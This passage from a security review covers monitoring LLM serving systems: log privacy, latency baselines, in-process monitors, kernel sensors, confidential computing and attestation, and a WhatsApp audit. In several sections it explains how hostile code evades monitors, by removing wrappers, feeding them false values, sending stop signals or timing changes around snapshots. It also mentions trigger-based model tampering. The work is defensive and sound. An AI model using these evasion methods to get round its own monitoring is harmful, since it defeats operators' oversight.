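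The smallest record is also the most sensitive because it contains everything the customers wrote. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging system saves the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the system masks before storage, and recording who reads the logs.

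If the operator masks a card number in a recorded prompt, the model will calculate slightly different scores for the next word on a rerun, and the result may no longer match the original. The operator would have to rerun the request before masking it, or keep the full text for a short time in a separate, encrypted store. A week of full records would take up about 300 GB in this example.

Detecting a slow copying campaign takes longer than a week. The operator could keep only the vectors that represent each query's meaning, but Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from such vectors. Plain hashes can also reveal text, since anyone can hash a likely prompt and look for a match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this guessing, but the operator still can't use hashes to tell that two differently worded queries cover the same subject.

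### Defining normal behaviour

A reference that works in one setting may fail in another, as DynaHug's did when Ali and Case tested it on a wider collection of models.

The safest time to produce references is at release, when engineers building a new version of the server can also record its weight hash, list of approved files and sequence of operations. They would have to do this often. Wang and colleagues show that Alibaba kept improving the performance of five of its main models for up to eight weeks after release. Their study covered more than 120 model variants and more than 10 types of accelerator. If every variant ran on every type, the operator would need references for at least 1,200 combinations, and any improvement could change the libraries, operations or timing.

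Updating the references automatically would save work but could let an attack through. Automatic updates would have accepted the malicious LiteLLM versions, but a reviewer might have noticed that they had no GitHub release.

There is no exact reference for how long each step should take, so LatencyPrism predicts it from the batch size and the amount of text, and raises an alarm when recent steps are much slower. It concentrates on the stage when the server writes the answer, because the time to read a prompt depends heavily on how much of it is already in the cache. With about 1,000 samples, more than 90% of its predictions were within 10% of the true time.

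In tests with deliberately caused faults, such as an overloaded connection between GPUs, LatencyPrism had a detection rate of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.59%. If the false-positive rate applies to each step, LatencyPrism would raise about 18 false alarms a minute on a server that runs 50 steps a second.

An attack may also have a smaller effect than these faults. If an extension added AiSPY's 2–5 milliseconds to every 20-millisecond step, each step would take 10–25% longer, and LatencyPrism might well detect it. A single delay of that size in a ten-second answer would be indistinguishable from normal variation. LatencyPrism also needs a brief warm-up period for new workloads or hardware, and it may not report an extension that was already active then, because the delay could become part of the baseline.

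Comparing servers with each other avoids some of these problems. LatencyPrism locates faults by looking for differences between processes that share the same work, on the assumption that they should behave alike. An operator could compare copies of a model server in the same way. This might expose an intruder who had altered one server, but not a malicious package that had reached all of them.

### The case for system-level monitoring

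Zhang and colleagues make the general case for monitoring in their February 2026 position paper. They argue that all complex software has defects and that language models have further weaknesses that better training cannot fully remove, so operators should expect some attacks to succeed and prepare to detect and investigate them. Companies already do this for ordinary computers with endpoint detection and response, which combines continuous monitoring with procedures for handling incidents.

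The paper also describes the limits of prevention. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, covers only the attacks they think of, and only while they are testing. Guardrails, which filter prompts, answers or actions, cannot follow an attack that develops across several parts of a system. Alignment training makes a model safer, but never perfectly safe.

These arguments apply well inside the serving process. Red-team testers are unlikely to guess a secret trigger, and a guardrail that checks prompts and answers cannot detect that someone has changed the weights. Alignment training does not protect against code that overwrites its results.

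The records that Zhang and colleagues propose are less useful for detecting hostile code that is already in the process. To detect tampering with a model in memory, they suggest watching for ptrace, administrators' access to the server, and changes to settings such as `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load an extra library into a program. An outside monitor can record all of these, but hostile code in the process can act without any of them. They also recommend checking a model's hash before loading it, which would not reveal a later change. They exclude attacks on training and ordinary software flaws, although both are important ways for an attacker to corrupt a model or get code into the process.

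Some of their other proposals do involve monitoring inside the process. They would record which customer's data each cache entry holds, when the server reuses GPU memory, and how much each update changes the weights. They also suggest detecting copying by looking for successive queries that differ by only one or two tokens. Like SEAT, this would miss most attackers who send varied sentences.

The paper gives no detection rates or overhead for its proposals. It makes a good case that operators need monitoring, but it does not show which records are worth collecting. To limit delays, Zhang and colleagues suggest running fast, fixed checks on everything and saving slower analysis by a language model for risky or ambiguous cases. An operator could similarly compare hashes for every request inside the process and rerun only the suspicious ones. But an attack designed to pass the fast checks would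 never trigger a rerun, so the operator should also rerun some requests chosen at random.

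## How can a monitor be trusted when the attacker shares its process?

An operator can trust a monitor inside the serving process only until hostile code starts running there. After that, the operator needs evidence stored where the hostile code can't change it: in another process, in the kernel or on another machine. Moving the monitor further from the serving process protects the evidence but gives the operator less information about what the process computed.

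All the code in a process can normally read and write the same memory. A malicious package could remove a monitor's wrapper and put the framework's original function back. It could also leave the wrapper in place and change the numbers the wrapper reads, so the records would keep arriving and look normal. Rahaman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a compromised Python package used shared memory to plant backdoors, bypass defences and steal weights from the application that imported it.

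Python's audit hooks have the same weakness. *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022), a change to Python's manual, warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. Hooks written in C are harder to avoid. According to Dower, a program can add them before Python starts, they run before any hooks added from Python, and Python has no function for removing them. But a compiled extension can still remove them by overwriting the memory where Python keeps its list of hooks.

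### The argument against monitoring inside the framework

Digregorio and colleagues considered putting MOAT's monitoring inside the machine learning framework but rejected the idea as "unreliable". Their argument applies even if the framework itself is not malicious, because a malicious model file can misuse the framework's own features. For example, CVE-2025-9906 meant that a model file could use legitimate Keras code to switch off safe mode while it was loading. A monitor built into the framework would be open to the same manipulation.

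ModelShield uses wrappers inside the framework. Ali and Case assume that the attacker has no administrator or kernel access and so cannot tamper with the kernel, the framework or ModelShield. This assumption is reasonable for the kernel, since a file under test should not have such access. It is weaker for the wrappers because they are Python functions in the process that opens the file, and the file's code could replace them without special access.

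Losing the wrappers would do limited damage, however, because they only label system calls. The kernel records the calls themselves, so a file that removed a wrapper would still leave its calls in the trace, and ModelShield has other ways to identify where an unlabelled call came from. A false label might help the attacker more, because ModelShield uses different patterns for loading and inference and could compare the call with the wrong ones.

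MOAT also depends on the monitored process for the signals that start and stop its tracer. A malicious file could try to send the stop signal itself and then do its harm. Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that their scanner resists deliberate evasion, and they know of no model files in circulation that attempt it.

Both sets of assumptions are reasonable for a scanner, because the instruments are in place before the file arrives, the test is short, and the attacks it looks for need system calls. On a live server with a malicious package, the hostile code may have weeks to probe the instruments and may never make an unusual system call. Digregorio and colleagues would then be right to distrust wrappers like ModelShield's, but MOAT's tracer would record nothing suspicious.

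### What each remedy still has to trust

The table compares five ways to protect a monitor or its records. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer.

| Remedy | What the operator must still trust | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sending records out at once | The instrument, until the attacker gains control | Anything the attacker does later |
| A sensor in the kernel | The kernel and everyone with administrator rights | Plain memory writes |
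| Separate processes | The kernel and the code that reads messages between processes | Harm done within the process that runs the model |
| Memory snapshots from outside | The hypervisor and its administrators | Changes that the attacker undoes between snapshots |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker, its firmware and the physical machine | Attacks after start-up |

Sending records out immediately protects evidence collected before an attack. If a server runs 50 steps a second and sends its records once a second, an attacker who takes control can alter the records of up to 50 steps. Sending a record after every step reduces that to about one. Similarly, ModelShield runs the model in a child process while the parent continuously empties the kernel's event buffer, so the record survives if the model crashes. On a live server, an audit hook could report each package's name before the package's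 code runs, so the operator would know what had loaded even if every later record were false.

Ordinary code in the process cannot reach a sensor in the kernel. Ali and Case note that a process can detect ptrace but not eBPF programs watching it. An intruder with administrator rights could still remove the eBPF programs.

Some hardware can protect a monitor even from the kernel. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology for encrypted virtual machines, describes four privilege levels inside each machine. Every 4 kB page of memory has separate permissions for each level. If the monitor runs at the highest level and Linux at a lower one, a compromised Linux kernel cannot read or change the monitor. The monitor could also prevent everything at lower levels from changing the server's code. *PS-UIE* (2026) uses privilege separation to check programs and libraries that are loaded after the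 machine has booted. Such checks could stop an unapproved library, but not a malicious one that has been approved. The page permissions also cover only main memory, and a model's weights are usually in the GPU's memory.

Splitting the server into separate processes limits what hostile code can reach. vLLM already does this to some extent. An operator could add a process that holds the sampling seed and chooses the tokens, and let the web-facing process keep the log. Hostile code in the GPU worker could then corrupt the model's scores but couldn't read the seed or edit the log.

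Separating the processes requires a modest amount of data movement. With 32 requests in a batch, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the worker would send 8.2 MB per step, or about 410 MB a second at 50 steps a second. The processes should run under different user accounts, so that one can't attach a debugger to another. They should also exchange plain data, because a format such as pickle could carry hostile code between them. A malicious package that all the processes import would defeat the separation, so each process should import as little as possible.

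A snapshot lets the operator examine the process without relying on it. The hypervisor pauses the virtual machine and copies its memory, and a tool on another machine compares the code with an approved version. Hostile code cannot undo its changes while the machine is paused, but it can do so beforehand if the snapshot's timing is predictable. If it changes a function for one second in every minute, a snapshot at a random moment has a one in 60 chance of catching the change. A 95% chance of catching it at least once requires 179 snapshots, which take about seven and a half days at one an hour. An ordinary snapshot of main memory also leaves out weights held on the GPU.

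### What attestation measures

Attested hardware protects a server from whoever controls the host. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. Before the owner sends the machine any secrets, such as a model's weights, the processor signs a statement of which code the machine started with.

*AMD SEV-SNP* explains how AMD's chips produce this statement. A small security processor loads the machine's initial memory one page at a time and updates a running hash, called the launch digest:

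new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, page address, page type, permissions)

Changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final digest. The chip signs the digest together with 64 bytes supplied by the virtual machine. The person checking can include a random number of their choice in those bytes, which proves that the report is new. They then compare the digest with one calculated from the approved software.

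The digest typically covers the firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, a small initial file system, and the processor's starting state. It does not cover later changes to memory, files the machine later reads from disk, or code it downloads. A model server usually loads its Python packages and weights from disk, so the basic digest leaves them out.

Operators can extend the chain, for example by having the measured kernel check each block of a disk against a known hash. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that the simplest attestations in use cover only the machine's initial state, and that newer systems use virtual security chips to record what loads afterwards. On the GPU side, *PAL*M* (2026) describes NVIDIA's H100 as attesting to its own configuration, such as its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode. A valid GPU report therefore does not establish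 which weights are in the GPU's memory.

Even a complete chain identifies code without showing that it is safe. If an operator had approved a disk containing the malicious LiteLLM package, the hashes would have matched. A break-in after launch would not change the launch digest. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes machines that repeat their attestation about every 72 minutes. Repeated attestation can confirm that a machine is still a genuine confidential machine, but the measurements of the code it loaded would not change if an attacker overwrote a weight in memory.

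Encryption also prevents the host from using snapshots to inspect the machine, because they would contain only scrambled data. An operator who wants both encryption and inspection has to put the inspection tool inside the confidential machine, for example at AMD's highest privilege level.

### A deployed system and its gaps

WhatsApp uses confidential machines to run AI features, such as message summaries, without letting its owner, Meta, read the messages. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone checks the server's measurements against a third-party record before connecting.

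Trail of Bits, the security company that demonstrated Sleepy Pickle, audited WhatsApp's Private Inference before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one of them, the server read some settings from a file after the hardware had taken its measurements. A malicious insider could have used the `LD_PRELOAD` setting to load a hostile library into the server and record every message, and the attestation would still have been valid.

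The reports also contained no random number from the user's phone, so an attacker who had compromised one machine once could have reused its report and the keys stolen from it indefinitely, on a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed both problems. It resolved 16 of the issues completely and four partially, and chose not to address eight that were minor or informational.

### Costs and published attacks

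Confidential computing can have fairly low overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. Well-configured servers lost about 1–3% throughput. Standard serving software lost 30–40% in some configurations, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but their method of paired runs is sound.

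Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending work to the GPU through the encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds per piece of work. In a test with 181 pieces of work per step, a step took 2.4 times as long with protection as without. Recording the whole step as a CUDA graph reduced the ratio to 1.04.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA's software switches off CUPTI tracing and restricts precise GPU timers, because both could leak protected data. An operator would therefore lose some of the best tools for recording what the GPU does, though system-call tracing still works.

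Researchers have also broken some of the protections. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites attacks published in 2025 on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalents, SGX and TDX. One intercepts signals between the processor and its memory, which requires physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a software-only attack on an older generation of AMD chips. It extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, which is enough to forge attestation reports. A patch has since fixed the flaw that the attack started from. *PAL*M* excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Trail of Bits notes that Meta had to add its own controls on which processors to trust.

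These attacks matter most when the adversary controls the host. An attacker who gets in through a Python package does not need them, because the package runs inside the protected machine and can read the serving process's memory as usual.

### Why runtime extensions are hard to isolate

Running each runtime extension in its own process would keep hostile code away from the weights and the monitor, but extensions would lose the direct access to tensors that makes them fast. Rahaman and colleagues argue that copying data across a boundary would defeat the purpose of an accelerator, and that the growing variety of chips pushes frameworks towards more extensions and less isolation.

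For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, copying the 140 GB of weights to an isolated extension at every 20-millisecond step would mean moving 7,000 GB a second. The two processes could share memory instead, but that would give the extension direct access to the weights again. Read-only sharing would work for an extension that only takes measurements, but one that speeds up a calculation has to write results for the model to use, and it could write false ones.

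TensorRT limits the data it passes to an extension, but the extension is compiled code inside the process, and no hardware barrier separates it from the rest of the process's memory.

Rahaman and colleagues suggest disabling unused extension interfaces and adding a trusted layer that enforces rules for each extension. Writing the rules would be difficult, because legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as AiSPY. The optimised version of a model also varies with the software and hardware, so there is no standard copy to check it against.

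Rahaman and colleagues also suggest measuring energy use and data traffic with counters that the process does not control. AiSPY adds a tiny transfer from the GPU to the main processor each time the model runs, which such a counter might record. Normal variation could hide a signal that small, and the researchers leave open whether the method would be reliable.

### Two designs for one server

Suppose an operator runs the medical chatbot from the earlier example and has to choose between two designs.

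In the sealed design, the whole server runs as one process inside a confidential virtual machine. Wrappers and audit hooks record its activity and immediately send each record to another machine. The protection reduces throughput by about 1–3% if the operator configures it well.

In the divided design, the server runs in an ordinary virtual machine. One process receives requests and keeps the log, another runs the model and its extensions, and a third holds the seed and chooses the tokens. A separate trusted machine, without the extensions, reruns 1% of the answers. If replay takes as much computing as assumed earlier, this adds about 0.2% to the total, plus the overhead of moving data between processes.

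Suppose an approved extension receives a malicious update, which the operator also approves. The new version changes the recommended dose of a drug whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The sealed design would miss this attack. The attestation would be valid because the operator had approved the files, and the extension could give the wrappers false values to record.

The divided design would probably catch it. If one request in 100,000 contains the phrase, a service with 8.64 million requests a day would give about 86 altered answers a day. Rerunning a random 1% of all answers would have a 58% chance of including an altered one on the first day, and more than a 99% chance within a week. A changed dose should produce a mismatch too large for rounding to explain. But by then, several hundred patients could have received wrong advice.

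A dishonest administrator at the company that owns the hardware could use the hypervisor to copy patients' questions from memory. The divided design would miss this because the server's processes would behave normally and every rerun would match. Under the sealed design, the host's software could read only encrypted data, so the administrator would also have to break the hardware's protection to read the questions.

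The operator could run each part of the divided design in its own confidential machine, which would protect against both attacks but cost more. If the operator can afford only one design, the sealed one makes more sense on rented machines whose owner the operator does not trust, and the divided one on the operator's own machines, where third-party packages are the greater danger.
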